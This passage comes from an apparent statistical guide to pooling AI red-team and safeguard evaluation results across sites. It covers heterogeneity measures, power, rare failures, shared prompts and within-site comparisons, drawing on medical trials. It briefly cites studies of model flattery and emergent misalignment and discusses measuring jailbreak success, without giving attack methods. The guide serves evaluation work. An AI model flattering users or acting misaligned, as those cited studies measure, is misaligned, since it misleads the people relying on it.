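It's common to misread I² as the amount by which sites differ. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, call it a measure of inconsistency, meaning roughly how little the confidence intervals overlap. More data makes the intervals narrower, so I² goes up even if the sites' underlying values stay the same. The effect is easy to see if the institutes' percentages are kept fixed and only the number of questions changes:

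| Results | Questions per institute | Largest gap | p-value | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 132 | 6.5 points | 0.11 | 55% | 2.2 points |
| Before correction | 1,319 | 6.5 points | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 96% | 2.9 points |
| After correction | 1,319 | 1.6 points | 0.10 | 56% | 0.6 points |
| After correction | 13,190 | 1.6 points | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 96% | 0.8 points |

With a tenth of the questions, the results affected by the parsing problem would have looked about as consistent as the corrected ones. With ten times as many questions, a gap of 1.6 points would have the same I² as the original gap of 6.5. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed the same effect of sample size in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* by simulating larger and larger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. I² rose rapidly to nearly 100%, while τ² stayed the same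 on average. They concluded that the decision to pool should depend on whether the differences matter clinically.

The Cochrane Handbook gives a rough guide to I² for randomised trials, with bands that overlap on purpose:

| I² | Rough interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0% to 40% | Might not be important |
| 30% to 60% | May be moderate heterogeneity |
| 50% to 90% | May be substantial heterogeneity |
| 75% to 100% | Considerable heterogeneity |

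The corrected pilot results have an I² of 56%, which falls in both of the middle bands. Deeks and colleagues warn that thresholds can mislead, because the importance of a given I² depends on the size and direction of the effects and on the strength of the evidence for heterogeneity. I² is also very uncertain when there are only a few studies. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026) finds no theoretical justification for fixed thresholds such as 50%.

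These bands are even less suitable for attack success rates, which are usually single rates rather than comparisons between two treatments. The closest medical equivalent is a prevalence study, which estimates the share of a population with a disease. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence in which the median I² was 96.9%. For trials with yes/no outcomes, the median was 22%. Prevalence studies are often so large that trivial differences produce a very high I². AI evaluators can run thousands of automated attempts cheaply, so they should expect high values too, and an I² above 90% shouldn't alarm them by itself.

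I² also has several formulas, which can give very different values. Higgins and López-López applied different versions to 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47.4% to 94.2%. The usual formula gave 92.1%.

It would be best to report τ alongside I², along with the p-value or a confidence interval for I². For the official, τ is the most useful of these because it can be compared directly with the 15% limit.

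### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

All of these calculations also depend on the scale of the results. For a single rate, changing the scale can't create heterogeneity where there was none, because sites with the same underlying rate also have the same odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It can still change the answer somewhat. Pooling the official's three sites using the logarithm of the odds would give a pooled rate of 13.3% instead of 12.1% and a Q of 8.1 instead of 7.2. Site A would have 46% of the weight instead of 67%.

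For the effect of a safeguard, the scale can decide whether there is any heterogeneity at all. Suppose that three sites each make 1,000 attempts with a safeguard off and another 1,000 with it on. The attack success rate falls from 10% to 5% at the first site, from 20% to 10% at the second and from 40% to 20% at the third. An analyst could describe the safeguard's effect in at least four ways:

| Scale | First site | Second site | Third site | Q | p-value |
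|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in attack success rate | −5 points | −10 points | −20 points | 42.2 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ratio of attack success rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Ratio of failed attacks | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 52.1 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms, as is standard. The safeguard halves the attack success rate at every site, so the ratio is the same at each one. But the sites started from different rates, so the drop in percentage points differs between them. If an analyst counts failed attacks instead of successful ones, the ratio also becomes heterogeneous, even though the model and the data are the same.

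DerSimonian and Laird found that differences and odds ratios led to similar conclusions about homogeneity in the medical reviews they examined, and they didn't expect the choice to matter often in practice. They made exceptions for trials whose rates without treatment vary widely and for rates that are all close to zero or one. Both exceptions are common in AI evaluations. For example, UK AISI's two wordings of one instruction produced rates of 12% and 0.4% for the same model.

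Ratios and odds ratios tend to be more consistent across medical trials than differences are, and Chaimani and Simmonds (2018), in *Introduction to Meta-Analysis 3*, describe them as considerably less heterogeneous. This may not hold for AI safeguards in general, but it would for a safeguard that blocks a fixed share of attacks. Trying every scale and keeping the one with the lowest Q would be a mistake. Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing a scale for being the most consistent in a particular set of results, as this can make the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.

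They usually recommend pooling ratios or odds ratios and then converting the result into a difference for the reader. The conversion requires an assumed attack success rate without the safeguard. With a pooled ratio of 0.50, the safeguard would prevent 15 successful attacks per 100 attempts if that rate were 30%, but only 1 per 100 if it were 2%.

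## Few sites, rare failures and shared prompts

A large p-value from the homogeneity test can mean that the sites agree, or that they have too little data to reveal a disagreement. Too little data is often the more likely explanation in AI evaluation, because few sites test the same model and the worst failures are rare. The test also assumes that the sites' sampling errors are independent, which is false when the sites use the same prompts.

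### How often the test misses a real difference

Suppose three sites each try each of 200 prompts of their own once, and their underlying attack success rates are 3%, 5% and 7%. The highest rate is more than double the lowest, but the expected numbers of successes are only 6, 10 and 14. With exactly those counts, the ordinary chi-squared test would give a p-value of 0.19.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For the chi-squared test, power depends on the number of sites and on this quantity:

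λ = Σn(p − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

This is the formula for X² with the underlying rates in place of the observed ones. For the three sites, λ is 200 × 0.0008 / 0.0475, or about 3.4. X² averages k − 1 when the rates are equal and roughly k − 1 + λ when they differ, so here it averages about 5.4. That is below the 6.0 needed for p = 0.05, and the test detects the difference only about 36% of the time. For 80% power, a common target, λ must be 9.6, which requires about 570 prompts per site.

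| Prompts per site | Power at the 5% level | Power at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36% | 48% |
| 460 | 70% | 80% |
| 570 | 80% | 88% |

The last column shows how often the test detects a difference between sites when reviewers treat p < 0.10 as a sign of heterogeneity. This threshold detects more real differences, but it also doubles false alarms when the sites agree. Even with this threshold, the test misses the difference about half the time at 200 prompts per site.

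Deeks and colleagues warn that a non-significant result "must not be taken as evidence of no heterogeneity". In the example, the sites would pass the test at the 5% level 95% of the time if their rates were equal, and 64% of the time if the rates were 3%, 5% and 7%. A pass therefore raises the odds of equal rates over rates of 3%, 5% and 7% by a factor of only 1.5.

Adding sites would help, but less than adding prompts at each site. Nine sites with 200 prompts each, three at each of the same rates, would give 59% power, while dividing the same 1,800 prompts among three sites would give 82%. Medical reviewers seldom have many studies either. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys of Cochrane reviews that found medians of 7, 6 and 3 studies per meta-analysis.

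Comparing lower harm rates takes far more data. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model. The same calculation applies when two sites test one model. A test using AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference 22.6% of the time.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. If three sites made 100,000 automated attempts each and found rates of 4.8%, 5.0% and 5.2%, a test for differences between them would give a p-value of 0.0002, but an official with a limit of 15% would have no reason to care. Deeks and colleagues say excess power is a problem for reviews with many studies but seldom occurs in Cochrane reviews. AI evaluators can run into it with only two or three sites, because automated attempts are easy to run in large numbers. Equivalence tests fit the official's question better,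 because they require evidence that sites differ by less than a margin fixed in advance.

### Why rare failures break the usual formulas

The formula for Q treats each site's result as a draw from a bell curve around its underlying value. That works badly when the expected number of successes at a site is small. With an underlying rate of 0.5% and 200 prompts, a site will average one success but record none 37% of the time. If it records one, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, though a rate can't be negative.

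Rare failures also distort the weights. Suppose that one site finds 1 failure in 200 attempts and another finds 4 in 200. The first site gets about four times the weight, even though both made the same number of attempts. The weighted average is 0.80%, whereas 5 failures in 400 attempts is 1.25%. A site that happens to see few failures lowers the pooled rate through both its result and its larger weight. Kulinskaya and colleagues note that meta-analysts traditionally ignore this randomness in the weights.

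The formula has no usable weight for a site with no successes, so software may drop the site from the analysis (Nyaga and Arbyn, 2024, *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data*) or make an arbitrary correction to keep it in. The usual correction adds 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures. When real successes are this rare, the added 0.5 can dominate the result.

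Deeks and colleagues advise against weighting by precision when events are rare, and say that even a risk of 1 in 10 may be low enough to cause some problems. They also explain that the 0.5 correction usually biases comparisons, such as between a safeguard on and off, towards no difference. If a site finds no successes under either condition, the standard practice is to leave it out of a pooled odds ratio, because its results don't show which condition is safer. At rates below 1%, simulations favoured Peto's method, which needs no correction as long as at least one site finds a success. But it underestimates very large effects, which a good AI safeguard may have.

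### Exact tests and binomial mixed models

An exact test counts the ways the successes could be split between sites instead of relying on the bell curve. The two sites with 1 and 4 successes had five in total. If their underlying rates were equal, each success was equally likely to fall at either site, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 37% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its p-value of 0.37 is twice the 0.18 from the ordinary chi-squared test on the same data. The same method works for three or more sites, but there are more splits to count.

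Exact tests still can't make up for a lack of data. With only five successes across two sites of equal size, the p-value would be 0.06 even if all five had come from one site, so no result could be significant at the 5% level, no matter how different the underlying rates were.

A binomial mixed model can pool rare results without correcting counts of zero, because it doesn't compute a separate standard error for each site. It treats each site's count as the result of independent attempts with that site's success rate, and assumes that the log odds of these rates follow a bell curve across sites, with variance τ². Software finds the mean and τ² that make the observed counts most probable.

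Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, recommend these models or their Bayesian equivalents over the older methods. But they warn that the fitting may not reach a stable answer with fewer than about ten studies or ten events, as in many AI evaluations. With fewer than three studies, Nyaga and Arbyn's software switches to a single common rate, which assumes the homogeneity an analyst might have wanted to test.

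A recent medical review shows how much the method can matter. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months…* (Shafeen, Al Qahtani and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of children who had had a rare inflammatory illness after COVID-19. Only 3 of the 432 children still had weakened heart function at least six months later, and seven of the studies found no cases.

| Method | Pooled rate | 95% interval |
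|---|---|---|
| Binomial mixed model, no correction | 0.69% | 0.22% to 2.13% |
| Older model, adding 0.01 | 1.96% | 0.96% to 3.96% |
| Older model, adding 0.1 | 1.62% | 0.75% to 3.49% |
| Older model, adding 0.5 | 2.23% | 1.32% to 3.72% |

The simple proportion, 3 out of 432, is also 0.69%. The usual correction more than tripled this estimate and gave an interval that excludes the observed rate. The researchers had planned to use that method, but switched to the mixed model during peer review and disclosed the change. Three cases are too few to show whether ten studies differ, and the researchers did not treat the older model's I² of 0% as evidence that the studies agreed.

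### What three clean results prove

The hardest case is when nobody finds a failure. Suppose that three sites test a model for a dangerous behaviour and find it in 0 of 100, 0 of 300 and 0 of 600 independent attempts. An upper bound is still possible. The 95% upper bound is the underlying rate p at which the chance of finding nothing in n attempts, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

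This is roughly 3/n, so statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Site | Successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Second | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Third | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Pooled | 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |

The pooled bound applies to every site only if they all have the same underlying rate, and these data can't be used to test that. The chi-squared formula divides zero by zero, and the weights for Q are undefined. Adding 0.5 to the counts gives a Q of 0.8, an I² of 0% and a pooled rate of 0.19%, but these values come entirely from the correction. The correction also gives the three sites almost equal weight, although one made six times as many attempts as another.

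Three sites can all find no failures even when their underlying failure rates differ widely. If the rates were 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%, this would happen about 20% of the time. The pooled bound would then be valid only for the average rate, weighted by the number of attempts. That average is a poor guide if the site with 100 attempts had the most capable attackers. Someone worried about such attackers should use that site's own bound of 3%, which is ten times the pooled bound.

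Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an estimate of the harm rate. Finding no harm in 520 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, but if the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 59.4% chance of a clean result. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. For someone who began with even odds between those two rates, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 44%.

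Clean results are much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. An evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% if the true failure rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

The evidence at 0.1% is weak partly because the two rates being compared are close together. But even compared with a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence. Pooling helps only a little at this scale, because if the true rate were 0.1% at every site, the three sites' combined 1,000 attempts would produce no failures 37% of the time.

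Better attacks can be more informative than extra prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts are for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. The 90% and 10% are invented, and an evaluator would have to measure them, for instance by running the campaign against a model already known to have the dangerous ability.

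Evaluators must therefore count campaigns rather than individual messages. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run one trial. OpenAI stated that none of four red-teaming organisations found a serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra. If each organisation ran one campaign, the result is zero successes in four trials, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate of a similar campaign is 53%.

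### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

Sites often sample several responses to each prompt, or write many variations on one idea. These attempts are not independent, because a model that gives in to a prompt once is more likely to do so again. Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-class correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m attempts per prompt, the variance of the site's rate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

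design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten attempts per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 400 attempts give about as much information as 210 independent ones. This could easily change the result of a homogeneity test. The official's three sites, with attack success rates of 10%, 15% and 20%, had a Q of 7.2 and a p-value of 0.03. If the design effect was 1.9 at every site, the correct Q would be 3.8 and the p-value 0.15.

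Published evaluations show that the correction can be much larger than that. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to the same 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, about 45 questions came from each underlying rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which gives a design effect of around 40.

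A simple remedy is to calculate a rate for each prompt and then treat the prompts as the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this, and groups each prompt with its paraphrases. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that calculates standard errors for clustered responses.

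Readers can make these corrections only if the site reports its unit of analysis. Kaur describes a disclosure for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the scorer rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were rated that way. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

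### Several sites with the same prompts

Repeated attempts within a site make its standard error too small, which causes false alarms. Sharing prompts between sites can instead make the chi-squared test miss real differences. If a shared list happens to contain unusually easy targets, every site that uses it will find a high rate. Because the sites' errors rise and fall together, chance alone should produce smaller gaps between their results than the test assumes.

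For two sites that tried the same prompts once each, the right comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the sites disagree. Suppose that each site tried the same 400 prompts. Site A succeeded on 40 and site B on 56:

| | B succeeded | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 36 | 4 |
| A failed | 20 | 340 |

The ordinary test compares A's 10% success rate with B's 14% and gives a p-value of 0.08. But the sites agreed on 376 of the 400 prompts. Of the other 24, 20 succeeded only at B and 4 only at A. If the sites had equal success rates, those 24 should divide about evenly. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their total, (20 − 4)²/24 = 10.7, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

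Cochran's matched Q extends this to three or more sites. If G is a site's total number of successes, Ḡ is the average of those totals, and L is the number of sites that succeeded on a given prompt, then:

matched Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(G − Ḡ)² / ΣL(k − L)

The numerator is a sum over sites, and the denominator is a sum over prompts. Prompts on which every site succeeded or every site failed add nothing to the denominator. Suppose that site C tried the same 400 prompts and succeeded on 48. All three sites succeeded on 32 prompts, exactly two succeeded on 12, and only one succeeded on 24. The matched Q is 6 × 128/72 = 10.7 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.005. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.22 for the same totals.

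If sites publish only totals, an analyst can't run either test but can still see how much the correlation might matter. When k equally precise sites have the same underlying value and their errors have correlation r, Q averages (k − 1)(1 − r) instead of k − 1, so dividing Q by 1 − r is a reasonable rough correction. For the three government institutes that used the same maths questions, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the corrected Q from 4.5 to 9 and lower the p-value from 0.10 to 0.01.

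The same correlation makes the pooled interval too narrow. With k sites and a correlation of r, the variance of the pooled mean is 1 + (k − 1)r times what the usual formula gives. For three sites and a correlation of 0.5, the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. Geneticists have a similar problem when the same people take part in two studies. *Reconstructing SNP allele and genotype frequencies from GWAS summary statistics* corrects for it with an effective sample size based on the number of shared participants. AI evaluators could at least publish how many prompts they share.

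Overlap between the sites' prompts also matters when no site finds a failure. If the 100 and 300 prompts at the first two sites all came from the third site's list of 600, the 1,000 attempts used only 600 different prompts. If the model nearly always responds to a prompt in the same way, the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 0.5% than to 0.3%.

### A fixed benchmark or the wider population of questions

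Whether shared prompts make an interval too narrow depends on which quantity the interval is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark might have included.

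Suppose a benchmark has 100 attack prompts, of which 10 always succeed against a model and the other 90 never do. The model's attack success rate on the benchmark is exactly 10%, with no sampling error. As an estimate for similar prompts in general, 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, because another 100 prompts might have included 7 or 13 that worked.

If three sites run this benchmark, each will find 10%. An analyst who pools their 300 attempts as if they were independent will report a standard error of 1.7 points. The correct figure is zero for the benchmark and 3 points for the wider population of prompts. The second and third sites confirmed that the first had run the test correctly, but they provided no information about prompts outside the list.

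Real models are less predictable than this, so repeated attempts provide some information. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables, a model tended to get the same question consistently right or consistently wrong, and performance varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, answers to the same question were less consistent. Sites that shared the table questions would therefore gain less from repeating each other's work than sites that shared the fallacy questions.

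Keller and colleagues recommend a mixed model that estimates each question's difficulty. In their tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower valid intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it relies on more assumptions.

An official deciding whether to release a model usually needs the generalized rate, because attackers will not limit themselves to a published list of prompts. But a test of whether two sites ran the same list in the same way should compare their results on those fixed prompts. The same results may therefore need two standard errors, a small one for the homogeneity test and a larger one for the pooled estimate.

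### Shared judges and attack tools

Sites may share a judge as well as prompts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that language models used as judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer or more confident responses. If three sites use a judge that misses half of the unsafe responses, all three will measure a true rate of 20% as about 10%, and Q will not detect the error. Matched tests don't solve this, because they compare the judge's decisions with each other and not with correct labels.

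Shared attack tools cause a similar problem. If every site uses the same automated attack program, and the program never tries a method that would work, all the sites may report no failures. Adding more sites that use the program narrows the pooled interval but doesn't make them more likely to find the weakness it misses.

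## Differences in outcomes and differences in effects

A site's attack success rate depends on its attackers, prompts and judge as well as on the model. Hospitals in a drug trial also differ from one another, but each gives some patients the drug and others a placebo. If slow ambulances raise the death rate in both groups, the ambulances' influence largely cancels when the hospital compares the groups. The death rate is an outcome, and the difference the drug makes to it is the treatment effect.

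The typical red-team result has only one arm (one group of attempts under one condition), so it also reflects the site's peculiarities. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. ICH warns that side-effect rates calculated from all patients who have taken a drug are hard to evaluate without a comparison group.

### Two models of variation between sites

The distinction is easiest to see in two statistical models from Edgar, Roberts and Sharples (2021), in *Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials*. Leaving out patients' characteristics, the first is:

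log odds of death = β₀ + u₀ + β₁T

T is 1 for patients who get the drug and 0 for those who get the placebo. β₀ is the average log odds of death on the placebo, and β₁ is the drug's effect. u₀ is how far the log odds of death at each hospital are from the average. In this model hospitals have different death rates, but the drug has the same effect in all of them.

The second model also lets the effect vary:

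log odds of death = β₀ + u₀ + (β₁ + u₁)T

Here u₁ is the amount by which the drug's effect at one hospital differs from its average across hospitals. Variation in u₁ is the treatment-by-site interaction. Subtracting a hospital's placebo result from its drug result removes u₀ in both models, leaving β₁ in the first and β₁ + u₁ in the second.

In an AI evaluation, T could be 1 when a safeguard is on and 0 when it is off. A site that tests only with the safeguard on measures β₀ + u₀ + β₁ + u₁ as a single number, and more data will not separate the parts. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* (Hemming, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in medical trials that assign whole clinics to one arm. It also notes that the variance of u₁ corresponds to τ² in an ordinary meta-analysis of trials. The τ of 4.0 points for the official's three sites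 came from a single rate per site, so it could be entirely due to u₀.

### Death rates and drug effects in CRASH-2

The CRASH-2 trial tested tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, in injured patients at risk of heavy bleeding. Edgar and colleagues reanalysed its data on about 20,000 patients at 271 hospitals in 40 countries. Some doctors had questioned whether the results applied to modern trauma care, because most of the patients were in low- and middle-income countries.

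Death rates did vary widely. In Nigerian hospitals, 23.7% of patients died within four weeks, compared with 15.3% in the whole trial. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, differences between hospitals accounted for 16.4% of the variation in deaths. The published variances imply that this includes the 6.0% attributed to differences between countries, which leaves 10.4% for differences between hospitals in the same country. In most hospitals, the odds of death were between 0.29 and 3.50 times their country's average.

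But the estimated variation in the drug's effect was zero, both between hospitals and between countries. The drug reduced the odds of death by about 11% on average, and allowing for differences between hospitals hardly changed that estimate. Edgar and colleagues argue that the doubters had confused variation in outcomes with variation in the treatment effect.

An earlier trial, of corticosteroids for head injury, had a similar pattern. Lingsma, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2011), in *Between-centre differences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials*, analysed 9,978 patients at 237 centres. The odds of death ranged from 0.27 to 3.71 times the average at most centres, and adjusting for age and severity of injury widened the range. The treatment raised the odds of death by 22% on average, and by 17% to 26% at most centres. The paper gives the variance of the effect as 0.02, but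 that would imply a range from an 8% reduction to a 61% increase. The 0.02 is probably the standard deviation, which would fit the narrower range.

### How much a variance of zero proves

The zero in CRASH-2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the hospitals were small. Hospitals contributed between 1 and 1,330 patients each, with a median of 22.5. A hospital with 22 patients would have about three deaths on average, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio would run from about a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. Even with 1,330 patients, a hospital where the true odds ratio was 0.89 would have an interval from roughly 0.66 to 1.19.

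Estimates of exactly zero are also common when the real variation is small, because most methods can produce a negative variance estimate, which analysts then set to zero, as *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* notes.

If the drug's effect had varied between hospitals as much as death rates did, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it using data from all the hospitals together. But it could easily have missed a smaller variation, such as odds ratios from 0.75 at some hospitals, where the drug would have worked well, to 1.05 at others, where it would have done slight harm.

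Nor does a uniform effect across hospitals prove a uniform effect across patients. Roberts, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Tranexamic acid in bleeding trauma patients*, divided the CRASH-2 patients by how soon after injury they were treated:

| Time from injury to treatment | Bleeding deaths with the drug | Bleeding deaths with placebo | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 5.3% | 7.7% | 0.68 |
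| 1 to 3 hours | 4.8% | 6.1% | 0.79 |
| Over 3 hours | 4.4% | 3.1% | 1.44 |

The drug prevented deaths from bleeding when doctors gave it early and seems to have caused them when doctors gave it late, as they did for about a third of the patients. The analysis by hospital did not reveal this reversal, partly because it counted deaths from all causes, and only about a third of those were from bleeding. It also averaged early and late patients together at each hospital. A safeguard that stops single requests but fails in long conversations could likewise have the same average effect at every site if the sites used similar mixes of single requests and long conversations.

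### When the effect does differ between sites

Conditions in CRASH-2 favoured a uniform effect. The treatment was a single dose of a drug that acts on a known biological process, so hospitals had little room to deliver it differently. Edgar and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to surgery or mental health care, where the treatment depends on who provides it.

In a trial at about 200 French employment offices, two job-counselling programmes raised employment by 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points on average. But de Chaisemartin and Deeb (2024), in *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments*, estimate that the effects had standard deviations of 9.2 and 8.5 points across offices. If the effects followed a bell curve, each programme would have lowered employment at about 40% of offices. Different providers ran the two programmes, but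 both tended to work better at the same offices, which suggests that something about the offices mattered.

Sites can also differ in whether patients take the treatment at all. The TOPCAT trial gave the drug spironolactone or a placebo to 3,445 people with a type of heart failure. Overall, patients given the drug died of heart disease or had other serious heart events at roughly 0.89 times the rate of patients given the placebo, but the result was inconclusive (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.77 to 1.04). According to *The non-steroidal mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist finerenone and heart failure*, the drug significantly reduced these events among patients in the Americas. Patients in Russia and Georgia, about half of the total, had far fewer events and no clear benefit. *Therapeutic approaches in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* reports that tests were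 much more likely to find no trace of the drug in patients from Russia and Georgia, which suggests that many of them were not taking it. Similarly, an AI safeguard would appear to have no benefit at a site that had accidentally left it off.

Every site can run the same safeguard software, just as every site in a drug trial can give the same drug, but attackers respond to a safeguard. A team that notices its prompts are being blocked and rewrites them will find the safeguard less effective than a team that runs a fixed list. Effects may therefore vary more for safeguards than they did for tranexamic acid.

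Differences between sites in the mix of harmful goals can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose that a safeguard cuts the attack success rate for simple malware from 25% to 5% but leaves the rate for advanced malware at 5%. At a site where three quarters of the goals are advanced, the overall rate falls from 10% to 5%. At a site where three quarters are simple, it falls from 20% to 5%. The safeguard seems to work much better at the second site, though its effect on each kind of goal is the same at both. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) describes a way to remove such differences by reweighting each site's cases to a common mix. If simple and advanced goals are weighted equally in this example, the rate falls from 15% to 5% at both sites.

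Chance can also make a safeguard seem to work best at the sites where attacks succeed most, even if its true effect is the same everywhere. If a site happens to record too many successful attacks with the safeguard off, both its starting rate and the measured reduction will be too high. De Chaisemartin and Deeb correct for this error and still find that counselling tended to help more at offices where fewer people would have found work without it.

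### Testing for a treatment-by-site interaction

ICH distinguishes two kinds of interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the size of the effect differs between centres but its direction does not, such as when a safeguard halves the attack success rate at one site and reduces it by a tenth at another. In a qualitative interaction, the direction differs for at least one centre. For example, a refusal message that reveals which word triggered it might stop a hasty attacker but help a patient one.

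Hemming and colleagues give a possible example of a qualitative interaction, from a Guatemalan trial of a programme to encourage women to give birth in hospital. The average effect across 33 areas was almost exactly zero, but the estimate for one area was about 8 fewer hospital births a month, and for another nearly 4 more. Neither area's 95% confidence interval included zero, though with 33 areas a few such intervals could arise by chance.

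For the main analysis, ICH suggests starting with a model that lets outcomes differ between centres but leaves out the treatment-by-centre interaction, because including it makes the test of the treatment less efficient if the effect is the same at every centre. If the trial finds a benefit and the centres are reasonably large, the analysts should check whether the effect varies, by plotting the centres' results or testing the interaction. ICH warns that this test usually has low power in a trial designed only to detect the average effect.

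The power is low because the difference between the centres' effects is estimated less precisely than the average effect. If a trial divides its patients equally between two centres, and equally between two arms at each, the difference has twice the standard error of the average. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect then has only about 29% power to detect an equally large difference between the centres. Similarly, a safeguard trial designed to detect an average reduction of 10 points would usually fail to detect the difference between a reduction of 15 points at one site and 5 at the other.

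If an interaction appears, ICH calls for "vigorous attempts" to explain it by how the trial was run or who took part. If a large quantitative interaction remains unexplained, the analysts should check whether the conclusion holds when they weight the centres differently. An unexplained qualitative interaction is more serious and may require further trials before anyone can reliably predict the treatment's effect.

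ICH's *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials* (2017) defines consistency as a lack of clinically relevant differences between regions, not as a non-significant test result. This standard is sensible for safeguards too, because large automated samples can make trivial differences statistically significant.

### A safeguard tested at three sites

Suppose that three sites each make 500 attempts with a safeguard off and 500 with it on:

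| Site | Attack success rate, safeguard off | Attack success rate, safeguard on | Reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 0.375 |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.375 |
| Third | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 0.375 |

If the sites had published only their rates with the safeguard on, Q would be 224 and I² would be 99%. An analyst would correctly conclude that the rates should not be treated as estimates of one common value. The odds ratios, however, are identical across sites, giving a Q of zero and a pooled 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.45. Attack success rates therefore vary between sites, but the safeguard reduces the odds of success by the same proportion at each one. The reduction in percentage points still differs between sites, as in the earlier example of a safeguard that halved every rate.

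The analysis has to compare the two arms within each site before combining the sites' results. Suppose the first site made 900 attempts with the safeguard off and 100 with it on, while the third did the opposite. Adding up their attempts gives a success rate of 15% with the safeguard off and 32.8% with it on. The safeguard reduced the risk at both sites, but the combined rates make it seem to more than double the risk, because most of the attempts with it on came from the site with the higher rates. This is one reason ICH advises trials to aim for the same balance between treatments at every centre.

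A site can make the same kind of comparison between two models. Suppose the official's sites A and C, which found attack success rates of 10% and 20% for the new model, also test an older reference model and find rates of 20% and 36%. The odds ratio between the new model and the old one is then 0.44 at both sites, so both find the new model harder to attack. Since C finds higher rates than A for both models, the gap between the sites probably comes from how they test.

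The within-site contrast cancels only what is the same in both arms. If a team attacks the unprotected model first and uses what it learns against the protected one, the safeguard will look weaker than it is. This resembles carryover, ICH's term for the lasting influence of the first treatment in medical trials where each patient receives both treatments in turn. A judge that makes more mistakes in one arm than the other will also distort the contrast, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for comparisons between models. And if a site's attacks never succeed even with the safeguard off, the site can't measure what the safeguard adds.

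### Why the absolute rate still matters

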